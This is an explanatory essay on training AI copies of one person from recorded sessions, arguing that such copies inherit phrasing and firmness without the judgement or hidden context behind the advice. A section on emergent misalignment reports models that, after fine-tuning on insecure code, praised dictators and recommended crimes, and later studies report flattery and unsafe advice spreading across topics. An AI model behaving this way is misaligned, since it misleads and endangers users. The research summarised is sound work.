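# Phrasing without judgement: what a model trained on one person's recorded sessions inherits, and how its fidelity is measured

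## What it means to train a model on one person's sessions

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, picking one, and repeating. Developers train these models on the writing of millions of people, so an off-the-shelf model doesn't write like anyone in particular. Researchers, companies and hobbyists now adapt such models to answer as a specific person would, such as an adviser or a former colleague. They may use recordings of the person's sessions, private messages, survey answers or published work. The literature calls the result a digital twin, a clone or a persona. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions as that person would, and acknowledges that no set of inputs fully captures a person.

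The **source** is the person whose records are used to build the model. The **copy** is the resulting model, whatever the method.

In an invented example, a business adviser has recordings of 100 sessions, and in each one a client asks her whether to raise prices. She read each client's accounts beforehand, but nobody reads them aloud, so they are not in the recordings. In 70 sessions she said "raise them" and in 30 she said "wait", always firmly. Somebody now wants to build a copy of her from the recordings.

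### From recording to training examples

The recordings first have to be transcribed, and few users notice that the speech-recognition software affects whether hesitations are kept. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) distinguishes a verbatim transcript, which keeps every "uh", repetition and false start, from an "intended" transcript, which keeps only the fluent sentence. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio whose transcripts mixed the two conventions, so it may drop a hesitation, transcribe it inconsistently or insert one that was never spoken. Wagner and his co-authors drew ten candidate transcripts of each passage from Whisper. The two most different candidates typically differed by about 15% of their characters when the speech was hesitant, and did not differ when it was clean.

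*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) explains that other recognisers drop hesitations on purpose so that the text reads better. This is harmless in the minutes of a meeting, but if the adviser had once said "um, raise, no, well, raise them", a tidy transcript would contain only "raise them". Hesitation is weak evidence of doubt, since people also stumble when planning a sentence. Still, a builder who has only the tidy transcript cannot check whether the adviser hesitated.

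Next the software has to work out who is speaking, a task called diarization. In *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*, Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge (2026) describe the published pipeline closest to one for recorded advisory sessions. They took recordings from a clinical trial of regular conversation with people over 75 and chose the five participants with the most sessions. The existing transcripts contained errors, so they transcribed the audio again with Whisper and separated the voices with a second program. They also tagged each answer for pause length and tempo, to restore some of the timing that plain text loses. However, their participants were chatting rather than being asked for advice.

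The builder then cuts the text into pairs of prompt and reply. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is the conversation up to some point and the reply is what the person wrote next. For *Individual Turing Test* (2026), Guo, Zhu and colleagues used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They merged messages that the same speaker sent within two minutes, paired turns within a five-minute window, and deleted repetitive replies that carried little information, such as acknowledgements. They ended with 12,151 conversations. These rules are sensible, but each also determines what counts as the person's answer.

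For the adviser, a pair consists of the client's description of the business and the question about prices, followed by her reply. Neither side includes the accounts. A builder who still had them could add a balance sheet next to the question, just as Hosseini and his co-authors added the participant's age, the date and the topic.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's **weights** are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix what it computes. **Fine-tuning** is further training that changes them, here on the source's own words. The training program feeds in a prompt, checks how probable the model made the reply that the source really gave, and shifts the weights slightly so that this reply becomes more probable. Hosseini and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

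$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is the question with its accompanying details, $y$ is the person's real answer and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The logarithm of a reply's probability is a sum over its words. In a reply of sixty words, the one that separates "raise" from "wait" is one term among sixty.

Changing every weight is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Most weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For such a matrix $W$ the model uses

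$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training touches only $B$ and $A$. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ four rows, which is the setting Guo and his co-authors chose, the two together hold 32,000. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report up to 10,000 times fewer numbers to train.

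*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized training sets and falls behind only when the data exceed what the add-on can hold. One person's sessions are a small set, so using LoRA should sacrifice little. Shi and colleagues trained a copy for less than five dollars of rented computing.

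A second reason to leave most of the weights alone is that full fine-tuning can make a model worse. Shi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on one person's messages made models jump between topics at random, and Guo and colleagues found that it substantially degraded their models. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 followed instructions less well after fine-tuning on a panel's survey answers. That could matter for a copy of an adviser, which is given instructions such as "ask for the accounts if you have not seen them".

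### Retrieval, persona files and mixtures

The other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and change what the model receives along with the question. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes the simplest version, which puts a participant's whole interview transcript and questionnaire answers before each new question.

A hundred sessions would make an unwieldy prompt, so builders use **retrieval**, in which software looks up passages of the source's record when a question arrives and adds them to the prompt. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a copy of the lead author this way from 434,085 messages. They divided the archive into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each turn the system fetched the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the current chat. The full prompt was about 31,000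 tokens long. Old messages made up 25,000 of these, and most of the rest were instructions, a description of his writing style, his scores on a personality test and a short autobiography. In the adviser's case, retrieval would find sessions in which clients had said similar things, but it could not find clients with similar accounts because the archive contains no accounts.

A **persona file** is a written description of the source's principles and manner that the model reads before answering. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, present a tool that writes one from chat logs, documents, emails or subtitles. Its public gallery listed 215 such files in late May 2026. The tool puts working methods and decision rules in one document, and tone and habits of interaction in another. They separate these because they think many failures of persona systems come from confusing factual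 knowledge, procedural judgement and surface tone. They also state that they do not claim the result is a faithful model of the person.

One clear advantage of the file over a fine-tuned model is that the source can open it and strike out any line she disagrees with. Its characteristic danger comes from condensing the sessions. Kassis (2026) warns in *mimeo*, which describes a similar tool for public figures, that this process can turn a conditional remark into a rule. A file on the adviser might well contain the line "Tell clients to raise their prices". Seventy sessions support that line, but it leaves out whatever she saw in the other thirty sets of accounts.

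Many copies combine several methods. Guo and his co-authors combined LoRA with retrieval, as did Shi and his co-authors. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from recorded video calls between strangers. They made a persona card for each of 710 people, containing questionnaire data and three excerpts of about 400 words from that person's calls. In some versions they added a LoRA trained on everyone's speech together, or a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state while it computes, meant to push the output towards one person's manner.

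### Phrasing, judgement and the rest of the vocabulary

Suppose a new client has healthy margins but almost no cash, and the adviser says, "Look, wait. It's not your prices that worry me, it's your bank balance." For the same client, one model trained on her sessions produces "Look, raise them. It's not your customers who are nervous, it's you." Another produces "It would be advisable to postpone any price increase until liquidity has improved." Anyone who has worked with her would pick the first model's reply as hers, even though it gives the client the wrong advice and the second model's stiffer reply matches what she advised.

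Guo and colleagues asked a volunteer and AI copies of the volunteer whether they preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities without hesitation. The fine-tuned copy breezily replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back. A copy with memory but no fine-tuning also chose big cities, but in longer and more balanced sentences. When the volunteer's friends ranked the replies by how likely they were to be genuine, the evasive one came out slightly ahead, with an average rank of 3.33 against 3.67. A gap that small on one question proves nothing about the methods, but it does show that a reply can share a person's opinion and still be judged less like them than one that doesn't.

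**Phrasing** is the source's word choice, tone, sentence shape, length and habitual expressions. **Judgement** is what the source would decide or advise in a given case, including what to notice, what to ask and when to stop. Kassis calls this selection "taste" and notes that some of it may be tacit, so the expert uses it but can't fully state it. A general opinion doesn't determine the decision in a particular case, since an adviser may believe that small firms generally charge too little and still tell one firm to wait before raising its prices.

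**Caution** is the part of judgement that leads an adviser to qualify an answer, ask for more information, decline to answer or refer the client to someone else. A copy can pick up a cautious manner, such as a habit of saying "it depends", without the caution itself. **Context** means the facts about a case that the source's advice depended on, whether or not the recording contains them. The accounts are context, and they are also why the adviser could safely be firm.

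**Fidelity** is how closely the copy matches the source on a stated measure. The measure must be stated because a copy's fidelity can differ across phrasing, opinions, decisions and caution. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to guess which of their five participants had given an answer. It was right for 49% of real answers, 44% of the copies' answers and 20% of answers from a model without fine-tuning. These figures reflect how recognisable the participants' language is and, to some extent, their favourite topics, but not what any of them would decide.

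A copy is faithful in judgement when it decides as the source would, whether or not the decision is right. If the adviser would tell a struggling bakery to raise its prices, a copy that gives the same advice is faithful even if the bakery would then lose its customers.

**Calibration** is the agreement between how confident advice sounds and how often it is right. When she sounds 90% sure, she should be right about nine times in ten. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a game with groups of three students who knew each other. One student had to tell which of two chat partners was a named friend and which was the other friend posing as the first. Students who guessed correctly reported 86% confidence on average and those who guessed wrong reported 72%, so confidence did track success to some extent. But only 17 of the 30 guesses (57%) were correct, while confidence averaged about 80% over all the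 rounds. Thirty rounds give only a rough estimate, but these students look overconfident, even though they were surer when they were right.

A copy of the adviser can therefore be faithful in several ways. It can reproduce her phrasing, so that clients would take its words for hers. It can reproduce her opinions, such as her general view of what small firms charge. It can match the decisions she would make for new clients, outside the original hundred. It can also match her caution. A client who turns up without accounts would test that, but the recordings contain no example of what she does then, because she had read the accounts every time.

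## What training on transcripts can and cannot teach in theory

If each of the adviser's replies is 200 tokens long, her hundred recordings contain about 20,000 tokens of her phrasing but only a hundred decisions about prices. Fine-tuning treats all of it as text to predict. How much of her judgement a copy can learn depends partly on how much of the training signal concerns decisions, and even more on whether the recordings include the facts behind each decision.

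### Small savings on many words

The fine-tuning loss adds up a penalty for each token of a recorded reply, which the model predicts from the client's question $x$ and the adviser's real words up to that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the reply. With natural logarithms the penalty comes out in units called nats. A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% costs 0.69 nats, and raising that probability to about 55% saves 0.1.

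Suppose that three tokens of a 200-token reply settle whether the client should raise prices or wait, and that the other 197 are phrasing. If fine-tuning improves each of the 197 by a modest 0.1 nat, it saves 19.7 nats in total. The decision is worth far less. A copy that has learned only that she says "raise" 70% of the time pays, on average,

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

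for the decision. Predicting every decision perfectly would therefore save it at most 0.61 nats, about 32 times less than the phrasing. A builder who watches only the total loss would see 97% of the available improvement in a copy that has learned nothing about which clients should wait.

The 0.1 is invented. But a copy's average loss on a choice between two options is at most 0.69 nats if the probabilities it assigns match how often she picks each one, however long the reply is.

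Training is also unbalanced because the model always predicts the next token from her real earlier ones. After a real "wait" it learns to talk about bank balances, and after a real "raise", about nervous owners. It can become fluent at defending either answer without getting better at choosing between them.

A copy can still learn decisions. The penalties add up, so a possible reduction of 0.61 nats remains after the gains from phrasing run out, and further training can achieve it if the client's words contain some clue to the decision. If the clue is obvious, a few examples may be enough. The calculation shows only where the early gains come from, but a builder with one person's sessions may well stop training early.

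### What the imitators of ChatGPT learned

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models came close to ChatGPT. To check such claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, largely from conversations users had shared online. They then showed crowd workers unlabelled pairs of answers to 255 new prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitator. The workers rated about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

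Targeted tests gave a different picture. On every benchmark the researchers ran, training on general conversations left accuracy where it was or lowered it. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT itself scored 31:

| Starting model | No ChatGPT data | General conversations | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
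| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The style transferred quickly. The AI model GPT-4 judged 57% of the untrained model's answers to be authoritative in tone, and 99% after training on the first 20 million tokens of imitation data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also gave a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT.

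The last column of the table comes from a narrower experiment, in which the imitators trained on about 6,000 factual questions with answers a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one specific ability is much more feasible than copying everything. The loss calculation suggests another reason, which they did not test. When the whole reply is "Frank Sinatra", nearly all of the loss depends on getting the answer right.

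"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes the failure of broad imitation to the small models having absorbed far less from the web than ChatGPT had. That gap mostly no longer matters for the adviser, since her copy would start from a model that may know more about pricing in general than she does. The paper's warning about raters still applies, because people without expertise in a subject tend to pick the answer that sounds confident. The paper also found that imitation can pass on some caution. The imitators produced less toxic text as training went on, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. However, ChatGPT was responding to the wording of the request, which the imitators also had.

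Later work mostly agrees that models learn style first, but disagrees about what further training adds. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that formatting and style stop improving after as few as 100 training samples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. They studied reasoning tasks, so the figure doesn't show what a model would learn from a hundred advisory sessions. Such results are often explained by the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and that later training teaches it which format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews supporting evidence that fine-tuning mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens and the confidence of responses,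 and left stored facts unchanged. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have defined the hypothesis in different ways, such as by how few examples fine-tuning needs or how few weights it changes. It also reports the critics' objection that on many tasks performance levels off only after a great deal of fine-tuning.

Sometimes the style is part of the ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, with a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The two used logical connectors and human-sounding asides with similar frequency on competition mathematics. The paper suggests that the smaller model had picked up a more expert way of reasoning along with the words. An adviser who thinks aloud would leave more of her judgement in a transcript than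 one who reads in silence and then gives her conclusion.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, defines the limits more strictly. It says that imitation can teach a model whatever an expert can demonstrate but nothing that an expert can only judge, and that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator. The limit on performance has exceptions, since some statistical models of expert judges outperform the judges they imitate. The claim about judgement is too strong for advice, because an expert demonstrates her judgement every time she decides a case, and a learner that sees what she saw may pick up the pattern. The adviser's copy is at a disadvantage because it doesn't see what the adviser saw.

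### Facts that only the adviser had

Write $x$ for what the recording contains about a case, here the client's description and question. Write $u$ for what she knew but nobody recorded, here the accounts, and $a$ for her advice. She acted on $x$ and $u$ together, whereas the training examples pair $a$ with $x$ alone. With unlimited data and a perfect fit the copy would learn

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_u p(a \mid x, u)\, p(u \mid x)$$

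which is her advice averaged over all the accounts that a client with this description might have.

Suppose that all hundred clients describe their businesses in much the same terms. Seventy have sound accounts, and she tells each of them to raise prices. Thirty are short of cash, and she tells each of them to wait. The formula gives "raise" a probability of 0.7. A copy that always gives the likeliest advice says "raise" to everyone and is right in 70% of cases, where "right" means that she would have said the same to that client. A copy that samples its advice in proportion says "raise" to a random 70% of clients and "wait" to the rest. It is right when both say "raise" or both say "wait", which happens in

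$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

or 58% of cases. Chat software usually samples with some preference for likelier words, so a real copy would fall somewhere between the two. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since a thousand sessions without accounts would only show the 70/30 split more precisely.

Both copies sound equally sure. She was firm in all hundred sessions, so firmness is among the easiest things to learn about her. Her firmness was justified because she had read the accounts. The copy uses the same tone for advice that is wrong for three clients in ten, or about four in ten if it samples. The model's internal probability of 70% for "raise" may be perfectly calibrated, but a client sees only one firm sentence.

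Training also makes the copy less likely to ask for information. If it kept a tenth of its probability for "Can you send me your accounts first?", its loss would be 0.11 nats higher on every training example, and no example would offset this because she never said it in the recordings. Some of the original model's tendency to ask may survive a short fine-tuning, but only because the training has not yet removed it.

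*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) describes this problem for imitation in general. Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation, in which a program learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Gao notes that sampling from the averaged distribution is mathematically the same as guessing the missing fact and then acting as if one had observed it. The adviser's copy in effect makes up a set of accounts and replies as if it had read them, and nothing in its replies reveals this. If a builder supplies the accounts but forgets, say, that the adviser also knew which clients were about to lose their lease, the replies won't reveal that gap either.

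Gao adds that the person and the copy can differ in skill as well as in what they know. If the person is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a copy that is bad at it will also seldom use one. Conversely, a copy may keep collecting information it doesn't need because the person needed it. Gao thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, could correct the copy's confidence, since overconfident answers would earn lower scores. But the scoring has to be sound, and scoring the adviser would require knowing how each business fared afterwards.

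*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) makes a related argument, taken from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, about facts missing from the model's own knowledge. If the adviser quotes the going rent on a particular street from memory, and the model has no information about that street, training pushes it to produce a rent anyway. A model that generalises from many such examples learns to make up rents. One reader of the essay objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, models trained on examples made things up less often than models that had gone on to reinforcement learning. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. The mechanism is plausible, but the exchange does not settle how large the effect is in practice. The averaging argument would hold even for a model with flawless general knowledge.

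Averaging does less harm when clients' descriptions reveal something about their accounts, as real descriptions would. Suppose that 20 of the 30 cash-poor clients mention paying a supplier late, and only 5 of the 70 sound ones do. A copy that says "wait" whenever it reads about a late payment would be right for 20 clients in the first group and 65 in the second, or 85 out of 100. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats this case formally. It separates hidden facts that the expert can see from those that nobody can, and shows that a learner can infer something about the first kind from the history of the interaction. A copy of an adviser therefore does better with several turns of conversation than with one question, provided the client happens to mention what matters.

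This theory comes mainly from work on robots, games and simulated driving, where the researcher can list every variable, whereas nobody can list everything an adviser knew about a client.

### When more context makes a copy worse

Giving the copy more of the information the adviser had often helps, but it can also make the copy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how, using two hypothetical models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The first model learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's behaviour very well, but on a real road the model fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. The second model has less information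 but drives well because it attends to the pedestrian.

This mistake, taking something that accompanies or results from the expert's action for its cause, is called **causal confusion**. De Haan and colleagues produced it in several simple control tasks and video games by adding an indicator of the previous action to the imitator's input. In Pong, the model with the indicator predicted unseen recordings of the expert better than the model without it, but played worse. They cite a similar result by Wang and colleagues from simulated driving. A model that also received the car's recent path had a better prediction score on the recordings (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove only about half as far.

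An adviser's client files could easily include results of her advice, which a copy could mistake for reasons to give it. Suppose a builder attaches each client's folder to the transcript, and the folders include the new price lists that clients drew up after she told them to raise prices. A copy can learn to say "raise" when there is a new price list. It would look almost perfect when tested on held-out old sessions. But a new client has no new price list, so the copy would say "wait". The builder should therefore attach only what the adviser had before she gave her advice.

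*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common special case, in which the imitator repeats the expert's previous action because consecutive actions are usually alike. If the adviser seldom changed her mind within a session, a copy could learn to stick to its first answer even after the client mentions an overdraft.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) connects this problem with the missing accounts. A variable that only the expert sees can create misleading correlations among the variables the imitator sees. In the paper's example, the wind affects both a compass and the expert's turns, so the two are correlated in the training data.

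De Haan and colleagues propose intervening, either by letting the imitator act under different assumptions about causes and scoring the results, or by asking the expert about chosen situations. If someone switches the brake light on and off, the driver's behaviour stays the same, which shows that the light doesn't cause the braking. Similarly, the adviser could look at one client's folder with and without the price list and say what she would advise each time. *GABRIL* (2025) trains the imitator to attend to the places where human experts looked. A log of which pages of the accounts the adviser opened might serve a similar purpose, although nobody has tried this with advice in the work discussed here.

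### A copy's own words as evidence

So far the copy has answered only one question. In a conversation it must also continue from its own earlier replies, which creates a new kind of error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert does not have that knowledge.

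The model works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. If the model chooses instead and picks box 1 at random, it treats its own choice as the same evidence. In the recordings, whoever opened box 1 found a prize there, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

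In symbols, let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the chosen box. A choice by the expert is evidence, so

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

A choice by the model itself was made without $\theta$, so the first factor has to go. Causal theory marks such a choice with the word "do":

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

An ordinary language model takes in its own words and other people's as a single stream of text, and it continues from both in the same way.

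For the adviser, $\theta$ is the state of the client's accounts. In her recordings, everyone she told to "raise" had sound accounts, so her "raise" is conclusive evidence that the accounts are sound. When the copy says "raise" to a client whose accounts it has never seen, the probability that they are sound should stay at 70%. But if the client then asks, "So can I afford a second shop?", the copy answers as she would have answered someone she had just told to raise prices, and those people had money in the bank. The second reply is therefore based on a guess made in the first. The client has no way of noticing, because the two replies are consistent with each other.

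Ortega and colleagues also ran a small simulation with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. A model that treated its own earlier choices as an expert's tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. The simulation illustrates the difference, but three runs are too few to measure it.

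If the conversation reveals enough about the hidden facts, the two ways of reasoning give nearly the same answer and the error is negligible. For example, a client who includes the balance sheet in the first message removes most of the problem. The error is large when the available facts are ambiguous and the model cannot find out more, as with a copy that has learned not to ask questions.

The proper training for such a case lets the copy choose its own reply and then has the expert say what she would have done at that point. Recordings can't supply this, because if the copy says "wait" where she said "raise", the rest of the recorded session still follows from "raise". Another session that begins with "wait" doesn't solve the problem either, since that client probably had different accounts. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the recordings contained every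 possible conversation. In 2021 they considered it an open problem and said that any solution needs some assumptions about what the hidden facts are.

### Can narrow training bring a whole character with it?

All these limits assume that a copy learns about the adviser only from her recordings. But a pre-trained model has also learned from text by and about many other advisers. A hundred sessions may be enough to show what sort of adviser she is, and the model could fill in the rest from what it has learned about that sort. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes a similar view of AI assistants in general, proposing that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training draws out and refines one of them.

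The main evidence that narrow training can change behaviour on unrelated topics is a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. One explanation is that insecure code is evidence of a careless or malicious author, and training on it makes the model behave more like such a person on every topic. The competing explanation is that the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour as well.

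Nadaf looked for the character inside one model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, after one prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and another that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because only the description changed, it alone caused the difference in the model's internal state. These differences largely overlapped across four unrelated topics, and about 82% of the shared pattern lay outside a comparable pattern for style. Blocking the shared pattern during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%.

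This matters for a copy of an adviser because recklessness and caution appear largely separate from phrasing, and fine-tuning can shift a model between them. But this is one author's work on one model, and blocking the pattern also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. The answers from Nadaf's own fine-tuned models also did not repeat the contrast with the security course. The versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained on the educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training causes part of the effect by damaging the model's ability to keep characters apart.

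How far a trait spreads beyond the topic it was trained on depends on the trait. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and measured how often the same trait appeared on others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate on the new topic was linearly related to the rate on the trained one, and roughly the same line fitted different models. Flattery appeared about as often on new topics as on the trained one, while unsafe advice carried over less completely. If firmness behaves like flattery, which nobody has tested here, a copy trained on price questions would be just as firm about hiring or leases, where the adviser might have hesitated.

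It is less clear whether one person's transcripts are the kind of text that has such effects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the relevant patterns, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. Advisory transcripts have human authors, like the first set, but consist of questions and answers, like the second. The experiment doesn't show which feature matters. *Story Imprinting* (2026), however, reports that assistants took on traits of human characters who resembled them, even when the stories conveyed a character's preferences only through body language and manner. The framing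 of the training also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a behaviour learned under an assigned role stayed within that role when the role was far from the model's usual character, but spread when the researchers first brought the role and the character closer together.

None of these experiments trained a model on a real adviser's sessions. If their lesson does apply to her, one can write what the copy would do in a new case as

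$$p(a \mid x, D) = \sum_k p(a \mid x, k)\, p(k \mid D)$$

where $D$ stands for her recordings and $k$ runs over the kinds of adviser that the model can simulate. Her recordings affect the second factor, the choice of kind. The first factor, what an adviser of that kind would say to this client, comes from pre-training. The wider disposition is therefore the model's prior idea of such a person. It will agree with her judgement where she is typical of her kind and miss whatever is peculiar to her, which is presumably why somebody wanted a copy of her in particular.

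A model can also infer the wrong kind of author from the transcripts, for the same reason. The adviser read every set of accounts carefully, but the transcripts show her hearing a short description, asking for no figures and saying "raise them" without hesitation. A careless adviser's transcripts would look the same, so a model that draws conclusions about the author could settle on the careless kind and be careless about everything else too. The security-course result suggests that stating in every training example that she had studied the client's accounts beforehand could be a simple precaution. However, Nadaf failed to reproduce the security-course contrast in models' answers, which is a reason not to rely on this precaution.

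## Experiments in which people try to recognise the person

In theory, a copy trained on one person's words should pick up phrasing sooner than judgement. One way to check is to show people the copy's words beside the person's and ask which are genuine. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test whether an interrogator exchanging typed messages could tell a machine from a human. The newer tests are harder to pass because the copy has to be mistaken for one particular person. None used recorded advisory sessions. Most used private messages, and the others used books, essays or television debates.

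### Experts and audiences

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten questions, the model answered each of them four times, and 425 people tried to pick the human answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

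The experts did no better than 302 readers of philosophy blogs. This suggests that some participants were spotting weak philosophy rather than statements that Dennett in particular would never make. Another 98 ordinary research participants, who only had to pick out the answer of an "actual human philosopher", scored near chance. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the experts' 51% is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

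Audiences can even prefer the imitation. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) took 520 questions and replies from 30 episodes of the BBC panel show *Question Time* and had a model answer the same questions in the speakers' names. Each participant judged eight pairs. According to the title of the version published in 2026, the impersonations were more authentic, relevant and coherent than the originals. Since the real replies were authentic by definition, participants must have been comparing each reply with their own idea of the speaker. They may also have preferred tidy prose to a transcript of unscripted speech.

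### Friends and strangers

Guo and colleagues used their Individual Turing Test to compare judges who knew the source with judges who did not. The source, a volunteer whose ten years of messages they had collected, answered 60 new prompts. Thirty were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and thirty asked for opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news.

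Five copies, all built on the same model with 7 billion weights, answered the same prompts. One used LoRA fine-tuning, one used retrieval, and one used a memory system that stores old messages as linked notes. Of the other two, one combined fine-tuning with retrieval and the other combined it with the memory system. The judges ranked all six replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

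The copies fooled the strangers, who preferred the replies of the memory copy without fine-tuning to the volunteer's real ones. The friends ranked the real replies first more often than any copy's. Both differences were significant (p = 0.00000005 for the strangers and 0.006 for the friends). However, the tests treated the rankings as independent even though a handful of people supplied all of them, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from these p-values.

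A new client of the adviser is in the same position as the strangers. The client may have read her website but has never heard her speak, and could easily find a copy more convincing than the adviser herself.

### Did retrieval carry the opinions?

Guo and his co-authors conclude that fine-tuning mainly carried the volunteer's style and that retrieval and memory carried the opinions. The experiment supports this only weakly, though if true it would fit the theory well and give builders a simple method.

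First, nobody checked whether a copy's opinion agreed with the volunteer's. The friends ranked replies by plausibility, and a friend who has never discussed city life with the volunteer can only guess the volunteer's view. That may be why they ranked an evasive reply about big and small cities above one that matched the volunteer's real choice.

The split between everyday and opinion prompts appears mainly in a bar chart of first-place rankings. Guo and colleagues' statistical comparisons pool both kinds of prompt, and there fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone 61% of the time. Half the prompts asked for opinions, so if retrieval had won, say, 55% of the comparisons on those, fine-tuning would have had to win about 77% on everyday prompts to reach that total. This is possible, but the published tests don't show whether it happened.

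The worked example doesn't settle the matter either. When asked about films, the fine-tuned copy named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval copy named action and fantasy and mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, and the combined copy named science fiction and mentioned *Interstellar*. Retrieval made the replies more specific, but the two copies that used it gave different accounts of the volunteer's taste, and Guo and his co-authors don't report the volunteer's own answer.

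There is stronger evidence that combining methods helps. Fine-tuning with retrieval beat fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons and retrieval alone in 69%. A builder could reasonably expect the combination to sound more like the adviser and to mention more of what she has said about pricing. The experiment didn't test whether it would tell the right clients to wait, because none of the prompts resembled that question.

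### Three minutes with a possible copy

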